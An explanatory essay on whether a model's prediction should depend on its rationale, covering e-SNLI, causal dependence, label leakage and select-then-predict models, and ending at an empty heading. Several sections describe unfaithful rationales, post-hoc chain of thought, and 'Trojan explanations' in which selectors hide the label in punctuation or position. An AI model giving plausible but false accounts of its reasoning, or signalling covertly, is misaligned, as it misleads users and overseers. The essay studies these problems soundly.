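# Should a model's prediction depend on its rationale, or the rationale on the prediction?

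## What does it mean for a prediction or a rationale to depend on the other?

Some machine-learning models return both a prediction, which is the requested output (such as a class, a chosen option, or an answer), and a rationale, which is the reason the model gives with it. Researchers in natural language processing have built models that work out the prediction from the rationale, models that write the rationale for a prediction they have already made, and models that produce both from one shared computation. All three kinds can produce the same text, but they differ in which of the two would change if somebody altered the other. This difference affects how much the rationale reveals about the prediction.

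Much of this research takes its examples from *e-SNLI* (Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2018). The task is natural language inference, in which a model decides whether one sentence, the premise, entails another, the hypothesis ("entailment"), contradicts it ("contradiction") or does neither ("neutral"). Camburu and colleagues paid crowdworkers to explain the labels in SNLI, an older collection of about 570,000 labelled pairs. In one pair, the premise describes a laughing child in a yellow safety swing, with a dark-haired woman standing behind her. The hypothesis is "A young mother is playing with her daughter in a swing." The label is neutral, and the worker's explanation is "Child does not imply daughter and woman does not imply mother." A model trained on e-SNLI takes in the two sentences and returns both a label and an explanation like this one.

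The workers were shown the label, highlighted the words they thought essential, and then wrote an explanation using those words. The highlighting rules also depended on the label. Workers had to highlight at least one word in the premise for entailment, at least one in each sentence for contradiction, and only words in the hypothesis for neutral pairs. So every human explanation in e-SNLI gives a reason for an answer its writer already knew, and a model trained on e-SNLI to explain before it predicts learns from these explanations.

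The two steps of the workers' job match the two forms that rationales usually take. An extractive rationale is a subset of the input's words, such as "mother" and "daughter" in the swing pair. A free-text rationale consists of newly written sentences. *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales* (Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith, 2020) uses the same pair to show what extraction leaves out. The extracted words do not state that a child on a swing need not be the daughter of the woman behind her, and without that step the label is not justified. Extraction suits tasks where the evidence is in the text itself, such as judging from a review whether the reviewer liked the film.

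A rationale is plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it accurately represents how the model reached its prediction. A rationale can be plausible without being faithful. Camburu and colleagues recount an earlier finding that a network with access to the hypothesis alone gets 67% of SNLI labels right, because certain words are strong clues to the label. For example, "friends" and "old" appear very often in neutral hypotheses. Suppose a model answers "neutral" to the swing pair because of such a clue and then prints the sentence about daughters and mothers. Any reader would accept the sentence, and it is a correct reason for the label, but it is a false account of how the model chose that label.

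### How the parts can connect

Here x is the input, e is the rationale (the explanation) and y is the prediction. In an explain-then-predict structure, the model produces the rationale first and then uses it as an input to the prediction. In the strictest version, the only path from input to prediction is x → e → y. Camburu and colleagues built this version from two separately trained networks, one that generates an explanation from the sentence pair and one that predicts a label from the explanation. The second network is a rationale-only predictor, which receives the rationale but not the original input, so the input can influence the label only through the text of the rationale. For this to work well, the rationale must be sufficient, meaning that it is enough to make the prediction without the rest of the input.

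Rajani, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *Explain Yourself! Leveraging Language Models for Commonsense Reasoning*, also give the predictor the input. Their task is answering multiple-choice questions, such as what people are trying to do while eating a hamburger with friends, with the choices "have fun", "tasty" and "indigestion". A language model writes an explanation from the question and the choices. A second model then receives the question, the explanation and one choice at a time, and scores each choice. The human explanation for this item, "Usually a hamburger with friends indicates a good time", was meant to complement the question, not replace it. The input x can therefore affect the prediction y both through the explanation e and directly, and the predictor may rely entirely on the direct route.

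In predict-then-explain, the model makes the prediction first, and the explainer takes that prediction as an input (x → y → e), normally along with x. Rajani and colleagues tried this order by giving their explainer the question, the choices and the answer, followed by the word "because". They called the result "rationalization" and used "reasoning" only for explanations written without the answer.

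A joint model is one model trained to produce both prediction and rationale from shared internal computation. Real designs are often only partly joint. Camburu and colleagues trained another model that turned the two sentences into one list of numbers, from which a classifier computed the label and a text generator wrote the explanation. But the generator also started from the word for the predicted label, which added an arrow from y to e. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, distinguished four options by whether the explanation comes from the input alone or from the input and a label, and whether it is an input to the predictor or only extra training material. When the explanation comes from the input alone and is used only for training, neither output reaches the other, and only the network's shared parameters connect them.

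*NILE* (Kumar and Talukdar, 2020) fits neither order. It generates a separate explanation for every possible label, so the swing pair gets one argument each for entailment, contradiction and neutral. A predictor then chooses a label given all three. Each rationale depends on a candidate label, and the final prediction is supposed to depend on the rationales.

The names are not used consistently. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) sorts free-text systems into these three families, but defines the explain-then-predict predictor as receiving both the input and the explanation, whereas the predictor in *e-SNLI* received only the explanation. *Natural Language Rationales with Full-Stack Visual Reasoning* (2020) also distinguishes pipelines of independent models from single networks trained end to end, and either kind can run in either order. It is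 safer to check what a system's predictor receives than to infer it from the name.

### One distribution, several machines

An arrow in these diagrams represents a claim about what would happen if a variable were changed. *From Statistical to Causal Learning* (Schölkopf and von Kügelgen, 2022) says that a variable X has a causal effect on Y if there are two values of X such that setting X to one gives a different distribution of Y from setting it to the other. Setting X means intervening to fix its value, rather than waiting to observe that value. So the prediction depends on the rationale if changing the rationale, with all else fixed, changes the prediction, and the rationale depends on the prediction if the reverse holds.

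In their example from genetics, the activity of two genes correlates equally strongly with a trait of an organism. Gene A directly causes the trait, while gene B only shares a cause with it. The original measurements can't distinguish these roles, but switching off gene A reduces the trait, while switching off gene B has no effect on it. Similarly, a rationale can directly cause a prediction or only share a cause with it.

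It is tempting to read the direction off the formula used in training. Jang and Lukasiewicz (2021), in *Are Training Resources Insufficient?*, start from the probability of a label and an explanation together, given the input, and split it by the product rule in two ways:

p(y, e | x) = p(e | x) · p(y | x, e)

p(y, e | x) = p(y | x) · p(e | x, y)

They match the first line to explain-then-predict, the second to predict-then-explain, and the undivided left-hand side to a joint model. An engineer who trains one network per factor and feeds the first network's output into the second does get the corresponding structure. But both lines are true of any joint distribution, whatever system produced it, so we can't tell from the formula or the outputs it describes whether the prediction was computed from the rationale or the rationale from the prediction.

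Numbers make this concrete. Suppose that for one fixed input a model chooses between labels A and B and between rationales r1 and r2, and that over many runs the pairs turn up with these probabilities:

| | r1 | r2 | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.54 | 0.06 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Total | 0.64 | 0.36 | 1.00 |

An explain-first machine can produce this table by writing r1 with probability 0.64, then answering A with probability 0.54/0.64, about 0.84, after r1 and 0.06/0.36, about 0.17, after r2. A predict-first machine can also produce it, by answering A with probability 0.60, then writing r1 with probability 0.90 after A and 0.25 after B. A third machine can produce it by picking one of the four pairs in a hidden internal state and writing both halves from that state, without using either half to produce the other. For example, the probability of (A, r1) is 0.64 ×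 0.84 in the first machine and 0.60 × 0.90 in the second, and both are 0.54. Because all three machines produce the same table, we could not tell them apart by collecting more output.

Now let somebody force one of the two outputs and see what happens to the other.

| Machine | Probability of A when r2 is forced | Probability of r2 when B is forced |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Explain first | 0.17 | 0.36 |
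| Predict first | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Hidden state, neither reads the other | 0.60 | 0.36 |

A drops to 0.17 in the explain-first machine, which derives its answer from whatever rationale is in place, but stays at 0.60 in the predict-first machine, which produced its answer before the rationale was changed. The last column shows that forcing the label changes the rationale only in the predict-first machine.

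The figure 0.17 also appears in the predict-first machine's ordinary records, where only 17% of the runs with r2 have the answer A. This happens because answering B makes r2 more likely, but it is easy to mistake for the rationale influencing the answer.

In general, a joint probability distribution does not determine which variable causes the other. *A Minimum Relative Entropy Principle for Learning and Acting* (2008) gives an example of two causal models that represent the same joint distribution but give different results under the same intervention. *Formally Justifying MDL-based Inference of Cause and Effect* (2021) uses the example of a city's altitude and temperature. We can state the probability of either given the other, but heating every house in the city will not change its altitude.

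*Bivariate Causal Discovery using Bayesian Model Selection* (2023) describes a further asymmetry. An intervention on the cause changes one factor of the formula written in the causal direction, but will often change both factors of the formula written the other way. Suppose we make the explain-first machine write r2 half the time instead of 36% of the time. Its rule for getting from rationale to answer stays at 0.84 and 0.17. In the reverse formula, both factors change, with the probability of A falling from 0.60 to about 0.51 and the probability of r2 given A rising from 0.10 to about 0.16.

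The definition of dependence is weak, though. One pair of rationales that lead to different answers is enough to satisfy it, even if the answers don't follow from what the rationales mean. For example, a predictor whose answers depended only on the length of the rationale would satisfy it.

### Why writing order does not settle the matter

A language model writes from left to right and computes each new word from the text so far, so later words cannot change earlier ones. However, this order does not guarantee that the later words depend on the earlier ones. In the first formula above, p(y | x, e) may equal p(y | x) for every possible e. In that case, the formula is still correct and the rationale still comes first, but it has no effect on the answer.

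A predictor that receives the input as well as the rationale can ignore the rationale. Kumar and Talukdar acknowledge this about one version of their system, which gives the predictor the sentence pair and all the explanations as one string. Nothing in that version controls whether the explanations affect the prediction. In another version, the predictor scores each label's explanation separately, alongside the sentence pair. It has to use the explanations, because otherwise it would give all three labels the same score. But they point out that it could still learn to recognise an entailment explanation, for example, by its style, and then simply check whether the sentence pair is a case of entailment. The prediction would then depend on the rationale's style but not on the reasons it gives.

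The reverse order has the same gap. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), a survey, looks at the explanations that Rajani and colleagues generated with the answer supplied and finds them nearly identical to those generated without it. The survey concludes that the explainer may not truly depend on the answer it is supposed to justify. (Another reading is that the explainer worked out the same answer for itself in both cases. Comparing the texts cannot decide between these, whereas supplying a wrong answer and looking for a change would at least test for dependence.)

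The rationale may also come first on the page but convey an answer the network has already reached internally. Kumar and Talukdar raise this objection to the two-network design in *e-SNLI*. They argue that the first network must infer the correct label before explaining it, because it learns to write the explanation of that label. Human explanations for different labels also tend to follow different templates, so the second network needs only to recognise the template. On this account, the actual path is x → internal answer → e → y. Swapping the rationale would change the printed label, so the label does depend on the rationale. But the rationale only passes on an earlier decision, and its stated reasons may have had nothing to do with that decision.

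The "must" in this argument is too strong. A network could learn to write a relevant fact about the two sentences without first determining how they relate. This is less likely the more plainly the explanations it learns from indicate their label, because the network then has more need of a label before it starts writing.

The same doubt applies to chain of thought, the reasoning text that a language model writes before its final answer. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) tests whether the answer can be read from the model's internal activity before the reasoning begins. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) report that a model's decision about whether to call an outside tool can be read this early. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) cautions that such readings may pick up the candidate answer the model is about to write instead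 of its final answer.

### A reason that fits two labels

Some rationales are true and relevant, but the label can't be inferred from them alone. Camburu and colleagues give the example "A woman is a person". It explains why the premise "A woman is in the park" entails the hypothesis "A person is in the park", and also why the same premise contradicts the hypothesis "There is no person in the park".

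A rationale-only predictor receives the same string in both cases, so it can't tell them apart. If it always gives the same answer to that string, it gets at least one of the pairs wrong, however good the reason is. Giving the predictor the sentence pair as well fixes this, but also allows it to predict y directly from x without using the rationale. Sufficiency therefore requires more of a rationale's text than being true and relevant.

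Rewording the explanation can meet the demand. For the contradiction pair, Camburu and colleagues suggest explaining that there cannot be no person in the park if a woman is there, which reveals the label when read alone. Most explanations in e-SNLI also reveal the label, since a network given only the human explanation recovers it for about 97% of the test pairs. The instructions probably helped, because they asked workers for explanations that would make sense to someone who had not read the two sentences.

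Rewording of this kind can become label leakage, where a rationale reveals the prediction so that an observer can identify it without using the reasons. Leakage complicates another measure of rationales, simulatability, which is how much a rationale helps an observer predict the model's output. Wiegreffe and colleagues compute it as the accuracy of a predictor that has both the input and the rationale, minus the accuracy of one that has only the input. A rationale that reveals the label can score very well on this measure. Hase and colleagues therefore also record whether the observer, here a trained model standing in for a person, can predict the output from the rationale alone. They estimate that human explanations leak in this sense about 97% of the time for e-SNLI and about 85% of the time for the commonsense questions. They do not count leakage as a fault in itself, and the reworded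 explanation about the park supports their view because it both reveals the label and gives a good reason for it.

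## What is a rationale for, and which dependence does each purpose need?

Whether leakage matters depends on what the rationale is for. A rationale might record how the model reached its decision, give evidence for a decision already made, or help an observer predict the model's behavior. It might also provide extra computation that improves the answer, or serve as a teaching signal during training. These purposes need different dependences, so a design that suits one can be useless for another.

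### What each purpose demands

A record has to depend on the process behind the prediction, not just on the prediction. Suppose two models both label the swing pair neutral, one because it compared the sentences and the other because a word in the hypothesis is common in neutral pairs. An explainer that receives only the sentence pair and the label gets the same inputs in both cases, so it can't write a different rationale for each. If it describes the comparison, its rationale is false of the second model. Kumar and Talukdar criticize predict-then-explain systems in general on this ground, because they see no reason for the explanation to match the model's actual reason for choosing the label. The strict explain-then-predict structure does better because a reader can see everything the predictor received, but the reader still can't see how the predictor got from the rationale to the label,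 or where the rationale came from.

A rationale meant as evidence for a decision already made must depend on the prediction, because the explainer has to know which label to support. The evidence need not have helped produce the label. The risk is that the explainer will also find support for a wrong label. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, point out that people sometimes explain in order to persuade, but that the person asking may not want to be persuaded. A model's user wants to understand its decision. They therefore regard the pursuit of plausibility as an ethical problem, and compare a wrong prediction accompanied by a persuasive rationale to a lie rather than an innocent mistake. *Natural Language Rationales with Full-Stack Visual Reasoning* connects this risk with explainers that are completely separate from the predictor,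 because their rationales can convince users that an unreliable model is reliable.

The direction of dependence doesn't matter to an observer who only wants to guess the output. The three machines in the earlier example produced the same table of answers and rationales in different ways. Without the rationale, the observer does best by always guessing A, and is right 60% of the time. With it, the observer should guess A after r1 and B after r2, and is right 84% of the time (0.54 + 0.30). The gain is the same for all three machines, including the one where neither output affects the other, so a rationale can have high simulatability without causing the prediction or being caused by it. But an observer can't learn from the correlation what the model would do if somebody corrected the rationale.

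If a rationale is meant to give the model extra computation, the prediction must depend on it, since text written after an answer can't improve that answer. *Natural Language Rationales with Full-Stack Visual Reasoning* suggests explain-then-predict for future work, especially on commonsense reasoning, where the model has to infer relevant information that the input doesn't state. Its own experiments supplied the correct answer and generated only the rationale. In one example, the question is why a man in a restaurant is pointing at another diner. The answer is that he is telling the waitress who ordered the pancakes, and the rationale is that she is delivering food and doesn't know whose order is whose. If the model writes this rationale first, the predictor can use it to find the answer. The predictor can also use the original input. The rationale is then an incomplete record of what the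 prediction depended on, but that does no harm for this purpose, and the text need not even be readable if the answers improve.

A rationale used as a teaching signal needs no dependence in either direction once training is over. The people who write the explanations may know the label, and the finished model doesn't have to write any. Camburu and colleagues motivate this use with an earlier classifier that told documents about Christianity from documents about atheism with 94% accuracy by using words in the message headers, such as "Posting" and "Host". Training on labels alone gives a model little reason to avoid a shortcut that works. Training on explanations might give it one, if shortcuts are less help in producing them. To check this, Camburu and colleagues trained a network to write explanations from the hypothesis alone. They judged about 7 of its first 100 test explanations correct,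 whereas a similar network trained to predict labels got 66 of the same 100 right. This comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of explanations, because guessing among three labels gets about 33 right, while a sentence written at random is almost never a correct explanation.

Each purpose also suggests its own test:

| Purpose | Dependence needed | A way to test it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Record of the decision | Rationale on the process behind the prediction | Make the model reach the same label by another route, and see whether the rationale changes |
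| Evidence for a decision | Rationale on the prediction | Give the explainer a different label, and see whether it offers different evidence |
| Anticipating the output | None in particular, as correlation is enough | Show the observer rationales from other inputs, and see whether the guesses get worse |
| Extra computation | Prediction on the rationale | Remove or replace the rationale, and see whether accuracy drops |
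| Teaching signal | None after training | Train a second model without rationales, and compare the two |

### The case for explaining first

Camburu and colleagues say that a more natural approach to inference is to think of the explanation first and then use it to decide on a label. They give no evidence that people solve these problems that way, and their crowdworkers saw the label before writing the explanations.

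A better argument for making the predictor use the rationale is that people can then inspect and edit an intermediate step of the decision. Suppose a strict pipeline labels the swing pair "entailment" after writing "A woman standing behind a child is her mother." A reader can spot the false assumption, substitute the crowdworker's sentence, and run the second network again. If the label changes to neutral, the fault was in the rationale; if it stays the same, the second network is also at fault. Kumar and Talukdar claim a similar advantage for NILE, their system with one explanation per label, arguing that changing a readable explanation is a more natural way to probe a system than changing the numbers inside a network. In a predict-then-explain system, the same edit would not change the label and would reveal nothing about how the model chose it.

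The edit is informative about reasons only if the predictor responds to what the sentence means. A predictor that recognises the style of a neutral explanation would also switch its label to neutral, and the repair would look successful. Kumar and Talukdar suspect that the second network in *e-SNLI* relies on style in this way, and they say that the two-network design offers no natural way to test how much the label depends on the explanation.

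### The case for predicting first

The basic argument for making the rationale depend on the prediction is that an explanation needs a decision to explain. Jacovi and Goldberg cite work in the social sciences that treats "why?" as short for "why this rather than that?". "He was thirsty" explains why somebody drank water rather than nothing, but not why he drank water rather than tea. So the right explanation depends on what he chose and on the alternative the questioner has in mind.

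Wiegreffe and colleagues argue that a rationale should be a function of both the input and the predicted label. They imagine training a model to write rationales from the input alone on a dataset such as OntoNotes, which labels the same text for several tasks, including identifying word senses and working out which expressions refer to the same thing. The model would produce the same rationale for a given text whichever task it was explaining. In the sentence "The bank raised its rates," one reason to think that "bank" means a financial institution is that lenders set rates. One reason to think that "its" refers to the bank is that the sentence mentions nothing else the rates could belong to. Neither reason explains the answer to the other task.

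However, Wiegreffe and colleagues add the proviso that the model gets no additional task-specific input, and the argument depends heavily on it. A model that receives the question "Which sense of 'bank' is this?" can write about lenders and rates before it picks a sense. The example shows that a rationale must depend on the question, which is weaker than showing that it must depend on the answer. (Their measurements of how well rationales indicate labels are a separate argument.)

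A more convincing version of the argument needs only one task. Suppose a model writes a rationale for "neutral", and a predictor that also sees the sentence pair predicts "contradiction". The rationale then fails to explain the prediction, however sensible it is. Either writing the rationale for the chosen label or choosing the label that the rationale supports would avoid this mismatch, so the need for the two to match doesn't favour either order.

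### Does a rationale written first hide a prediction?

Kumar and Talukdar argue that explain-first systems don't really explain first, because a network must infer the correct label before it can explain it. They conclude that the two-network design in *e-SNLI* resembles post-hoc explanation, and they cite inconsistencies that other researchers found in the generated explanations. This evidence is weak, since a network that generated explanations without first inferring a label could produce inconsistent ones just as easily.

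Jacovi and Goldberg raise a similar objection to models that select words from the input and then predict from those words alone. The selecting component may first predict an answer and then select words that lead the predictor to the same answer. They call this "predict-select-predict".

One reply is that a reasoner can weigh reasons before settling on an answer. Someone comparing the swing sentences can notice that the premise mentions a woman and a child, and that the hypothesis makes them mother and daughter, before deciding whether the pair is neutral or contradictory. The question is enough to guide what this person looks for. Jacovi and Goldberg allow for this by distinguishing text selected as evidence for an earlier decision from text selected as a summary, with the expectation that an answer will be worked out from it later. They think a model could produce real summaries if its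 selecting component were designed to summarise and had no access to the final task, but they say this is hard to achieve and that no model at the time did it.

So the reply shows that a model can explain before deciding, but not that a given model does. A model trained on e-SNLI probably doesn't, because explanations such as "Child does not imply daughter" already state a judgement about how the sentences relate. Notes on what each sentence mentions would leave more of the decision for later.

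The objection is also weaker than it seems, because even if a model has an early prediction, that prediction may not be final. A model might lean towards "neutral", write out reasons that point to "contradiction", and change its answer because of them. How often this happens is an empirical question, and it could differ between models and tasks.

Predict-first systems also have a hidden stage, the computation that produces the label before the explainer begins. An explainer that receives only the input and the label has no access to this computation, so predicting first doesn't give it the reasons for the label it has to explain.

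### Do people report how they reached their conclusions?

Both sides of this argument appeal to how people reason, and philosophers have long separated how somebody reaches a conclusion from what justifies it. Reichenbach (1938) introduced the terms "context of discovery" and "context of justification" for these in *Experience and Prediction*. He observed that actual thinking is vague, fluctuates and often skips steps, and he left the study of it to psychology. The theory of knowledge instead builds a "rational reconstruction" that replaces the real steps with justifiable ones. He compared this to a mathematician's published proof, which may differ from the way the mathematician found it. In his view, a reconstruction is not at fault for differing from actual thinking. The same is true of a rationale offered as evidence, but such a difference is a valid objection to a rationale offered as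 a record of the actual thinking.

People may not know which of the two they are giving. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a study in which passersby judged the quality of four identical pairs of stockings. They chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most. None mentioned position as a reason, and virtually all denied its influence when asked. Nisbett and Wilson propose that people answer such questions by judging what could plausibly be the cause, without observing their own thinking. In another study, participants assessed a job applicant and reported what had influenced them. Their reports correlated at 0.77 to 0.99 with the predictions of outsiders who had seen only brief descriptions of the possible influences. Both groups were accurate about what influenced judgements of the applicant's intelligence, but not about what influenced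 how much participants liked her. Nisbett and Wilson concede that some people may have denied the position effect to avoid looking foolish, and that their studies don't show that people could never report accurately. Critics later disputed the statistics of the applicant study and argued that people do have some access to their reasons. *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2006) calls the article's legacy mixed, because researchers cited it very widely but no experimental programme was continuing its work.

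The applicant study suggests a useful standard for models. Nisbett and Wilson argue that an accurate report is evidence of awareness only if it is more accurate than one an observer could give from a general description of the situation. Similarly, if someone who saw only the input and the label could have written the same rationale, its accuracy is little evidence that the model had access to its own process.

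### One user with several purposes

Jacovi and Goldberg describe three uses for highlighted words: disputing a decision, debugging a model and taking advice from it. A single person may need all three. Suppose a benefits caseworker uses and maintains a model that sorts appeal letters into "uphold" and "reject". The model highlights some words in each letter along with its prediction.

She first uses the model for advice on a letter she hasn't decided. If she already trusts the model, she can use the highlight to find the part of the letter that matters. Evidence chosen after the prediction is good enough for this, because she can read the passage and judge it for herself. If she is still deciding whether to trust the model, she can compare the highlight with what she would expect, and trust the model less if it highlights punctuation and words like "the". For this she needs the highlight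 to be a record of what the model used, because a separate explainer that picked out sensible words for any prediction would make the model look trustworthy regardless of how it worked.

Next, she disputes a rejection. She might complain that the model wrongly ignored a paragraph about the claimant's illness. To show this from the highlight, she needs to know that the words outside it didn't influence the prediction, either directly or by affecting which words were highlighted. Or she might complain that the highlighted words don't justify a rejection. She can also make this second complaint if the highlight was chosen after the prediction, but someone defending the model could then reply that the decision rested on other parts of the letter.

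When the model keeps making mistakes, she has to debug it. Jacovi and Goldberg distinguish errors where the model focused on the wrong part of the input from errors where it drew the wrong conclusion from the right part, since the two need different repairs. She can use the highlight to tell them apart only if the prediction depends on it. If the model picked the highlight after predicting from the whole letter, a bad highlight might be a fault in the explainer alone, and fixing that fault would not change any prediction.

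This seems to favour explaining first for disputes and debugging, but Jacovi and Goldberg also adapt all three uses to a model that predicts first. The caseworker would pick out the words she thinks support "uphold" and run the predictor on those words alone. If it still predicted "reject", she would have grounds to dispute how it reads them. If it predicted "uphold", she could look for the smallest addition that turns the prediction back to "reject". She would learn how the predictor responds to particular words by changing its input herself, whether or not the original highlight influenced the prediction.

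## Does predicting only from selected words make the selection a true explanation?

To dispute a rejection, the caseworker needed to know that the words outside the highlight did not influence the prediction. Select-then-predict models, the extractive kind of explain-then-predict model, come closest to guaranteeing this. A selector picks out some of the input's words, and a predictor makes the prediction from those words alone.

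### How the two parts work and learn

Let x be the input, a list of n words. The selector m_s reads all of x and returns a mask, which is a list of n ones and zeros with a 1 for each word to keep. Multiplying the mask by the text, word by word (the ⊙ below), blanks out the other words, and the predictor m_p receives the result:

m(x) = m_p(m_s(x) ⊙ x)

For the text "It smells of stale cereal", the mask 0 0 0 1 1 leaves three blanks followed by "stale cereal". In many versions the blanks stay in place, so the predictor also receives the positions of the selected words.

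Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016) introduced the modern form of this design in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*. They trained their model on texts such as beer reviews, with the reviewers' ratings but no examples of which words to select, so the selector had to learn from the predictor's success. Networks normally learn by tracing how a small change in each number would change the error, but a word is either selected or not, so that choice can't change by a small amount. Lei and colleagues therefore used REINFORCE, which samples selections at random and makes those that led to good predictions more likely. Bastings and colleagues (2019) replaced it with a mathematical trick that makes it possible to trace small changes through the random choice.

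Accuracy alone would favour selecting the whole text, so training also includes penalties for length and for gaps. Lei and colleagues charged for every selected word and for every switch between selected and unselected words. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing the Rationale-Input Alignment for Self-explaining Rationalization*, give a widely used later version:

penalty = λ1 · |share of words selected − α| + λ2 · (number of switches)

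Here α is the target share, and λ1 and λ2 set the weight of each part. Suppose α is 0.2 and the selector keeps three words from the middle of a ten-word text. The first part is λ1 × 0.1 whichever three words it keeps. There are two switches if the words are next to each other and six if they are scattered, so training favours the unbroken phrase.

Lei and colleagues' model did well by the usual measures. It was about as accurate as a model that read the full text, and up to 96% of the words it selected were also marked by human annotators.

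FRESH, a system by Jain and colleagues (2020), separates selection from prediction. A first model learns the task from full texts. A scoring method then estimates how much each word mattered to that model, and the highest-scoring words become the selection. A second model learns the task from the selected words only.

### What the mask guarantees

Once the mask is fixed, an unselected word can't affect the prediction, a property Liu and colleagues call "certification of exclusion." But the selector reads the whole text, so an unselected word can change which words it keeps, and thereby change the prediction. Their conclusion that unselected text contributes nothing to the prediction is therefore too strong. As in any strict explain-then-predict model, the selected words show what the predictor received, but not why the selector chose them or how the predictor used them.

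Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate the gap with an invented film review: "Interesting movie about the history of Iran, only disappointed that it's so short." Suppose that in the training data "Iran" is a stronger sign of a negative review than "disappointed", since people also write "not disappointed". Suppose also that the selector has learned to imitate human highlights, which avoid giving "Iran" as a reason. The selector could then infer "negative" from "Iran" but pass only "disappointed" to the predictor. Changing "Iran" to "Hawaii" would make the prediction positive, although "Iran" was never in the highlight.

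The predictor can learn to rely on "disappointed" because the selector passes the word on only when it has already classified the text as negative. Among the texts that reach the predictor, the word is therefore an excellent sign of a negative label. A reader of the highlight would think the model had put too much weight on "disappointed" and would miss its bias about Iran.

The same thing can happen even when there is no word that people would rather not mention. In another of their examples, a long review of a book holder praises its strength and complains about its price and loose clamps. One imaginary selector passes on only the word "nice", and the predictor answers "positive". The predictor could hardly answer anything else, so the selector must have weighed the praise against the complaints, and the highlight can't show that weighing. A second imaginary selector passes on a longer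 summary with points on both sides, which leaves the predictor something to weigh. But a longer highlight doesn't prove that the predictor did the weighing, since "predict-select-predict" can produce one too.

### Labels hidden in the selection

In these two examples, the selected words at least suggest the label. Jacovi and Goldberg also describe "Trojan explanations", selections that transmit the label through a feature that a reader would never think to look at. The selector might keep commas for one class and full stops for the other, or it might keep words near the beginning of the text for one class and near the end for the other, so that the mask alone reveals the label. It might also leave one class as the default. For example, if it keeps praise whenever a review is positive, the predictor can answer "negative" whenever there is no praise, whatever words are selected instead.

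To test whether real models leave such signals, they trained a separate classifier to predict each model's decision from the mask alone, without the words. The table gives its accuracy in per cent on film-review sentences (SST-2), news stories on four topics (AGNews) and full film reviews (IMDB). One case is missing because they could not get training to work.

| Source of the masks | SST-2 | AGNews | IMDB |
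| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chance | 50.0 | 25.0 | 50.0 |
| Lei and colleagues | 59.7 | 41.4 | 69.1 |
| Bastings and colleagues | 62.8 | 42.4 | – |
| FRESH | 52.2 | 35.4 | 54.2 |

They also tried to predict the decision from the selected text's length and its counts of punctuation marks and capital letters. On AGNews this gave between 43% and 48%, depending on the model, compared with 41% from the same features of the full text.

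Jacovi and Goldberg say the mask test shows that the predictor isn't guaranteed to ignore the signal, but doesn't prove that the predictor uses it. Even a selector that picks exactly the right phrases can leave a signal. If people tend to complain in longer phrases than they praise, for example, its masks will be longer for negative reviews. The label would then be partly predictable from the mask, even if the predictor relied only on what the words meant.

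Select-then-predict models usually make more errors than similar models that read the full text. On SST-2, for instance, the number of errors rose by 23% for Lei and colleagues' design, 3% for Bastings and colleagues' and 90% for FRESH. (The underlying networks differ, so these figures can't be used to rank the three designs.) A selector that worked out the answer from the full text and encoded it perfectly in its choice of words would lose no accuracy, so the extra errors are some evidence that these models either weren't using such a code or were using it imperfectly.

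### Why joint training rewards a code

In *Have We Learned to Explain?*, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) show that encoding can be the best solution under a joint training objective. They study methods that score the selector and predictor jointly by the probability given to the correct label, minus a penalty for each selected input. They prove that if the full input determines the label, and there are at least as many inputs as classes, the best-scoring solution selects at most one input per example.

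For news stories on four topics, the selector could keep only the first word of a story about sport, only the second word of a story about business, and so on. The predictor would learn to use the word's position and ignore the word itself. This method selects only one word per story and loses no accuracy. A selection that gave real evidence of the topic would usually need more words, so the length penalty, which is meant to keep rationales readable, would make it score worse than the position code.

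This happened with L2X, which trains the selector and predictor together. Jethani and colleagues limited it to one pixel per image on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. L2X classified 96.0% of the images correctly, compared with 97.8% for a model that received every pixel. They gave the same selected pixels to EVAL-X, a separately trained predictor that had never learned from L2X's selections. EVAL-X classified 11.4% correctly, close to the 10% expected from guessing among ten digits.

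Training can also reach a code by accident. Liu and colleagues show a beer review with a negative label for aroma. Human annotators marked the phrase about stale cereal grains, while a jointly trained model selected only a hyphen and still predicted "negative". They explain how this could come about. Early in training, the selector happens to pick hyphens from some negative reviews, and the predictor starts to treat a hyphen as a sign of a negative review. The selector then gets better results by picking hyphens from negative reviews and avoiding them in positive ones, which strengthens the predictor's habit. (They call the example cherry-picked, so it doesn't show how often this happens.)

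Separate training breaks this loop, because the selector in FRESH gets no reward for helping the second model. But the second model still learns from the selections, so it can pick up any regularity that the first model and the scoring method happen to leave in them. The mask test gives mixed evidence on how much separate training helps. FRESH's masks revealed less than the others on the three datasets in the table, but more on two further datasets.

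Jointly trained models also tend to omit what Jethani and colleagues call control flow features, inputs that determine which other inputs matter. Their example is predicting whether patients with chest pain will die, using troponin, a blood measurement that indicates heart injury. If troponin is abnormal, an image of the heart is informative, and if it is normal, a chest X-ray may be more useful. A selector can check the troponin level and pass on only the relevant image. The predictor can infer the troponin result from the type of image, so selecting troponin as well would increase the penalty for selecting inputs without improving the prediction. A doctor would then see the image but not that the blood test had determined its relevance. In simulated data with a known control flow feature, L2X selected that feature in 24% to 62% of cases.

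Concept bottleneck models have a similar problem, although they don't select words. These models first score an input on concepts that people have named, such as "has a red wing" for a photograph of a bird, and then predict the label from the scores alone. Each score is supposed to measure the concept it is named after. But if the scores can be fractions and the two stages are trained together, the first stage might score a red wing at 0.91 for one species and 0.93 for another. A reader would take both scores to mean "almost certainly red", but the second stage can use the difference to tell the species apart. The label has leaked through the concept score, as it can leak through the choice of words. Rounding every score to yes or no removes this channel, but combinations of wrong yes-or-no answers could still encode the label. Jethani and colleagues describe a related danger in methods where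 a network produces a small formula to explain each case, because the numbers in the formula can encode the answer.

### A definition of encoding

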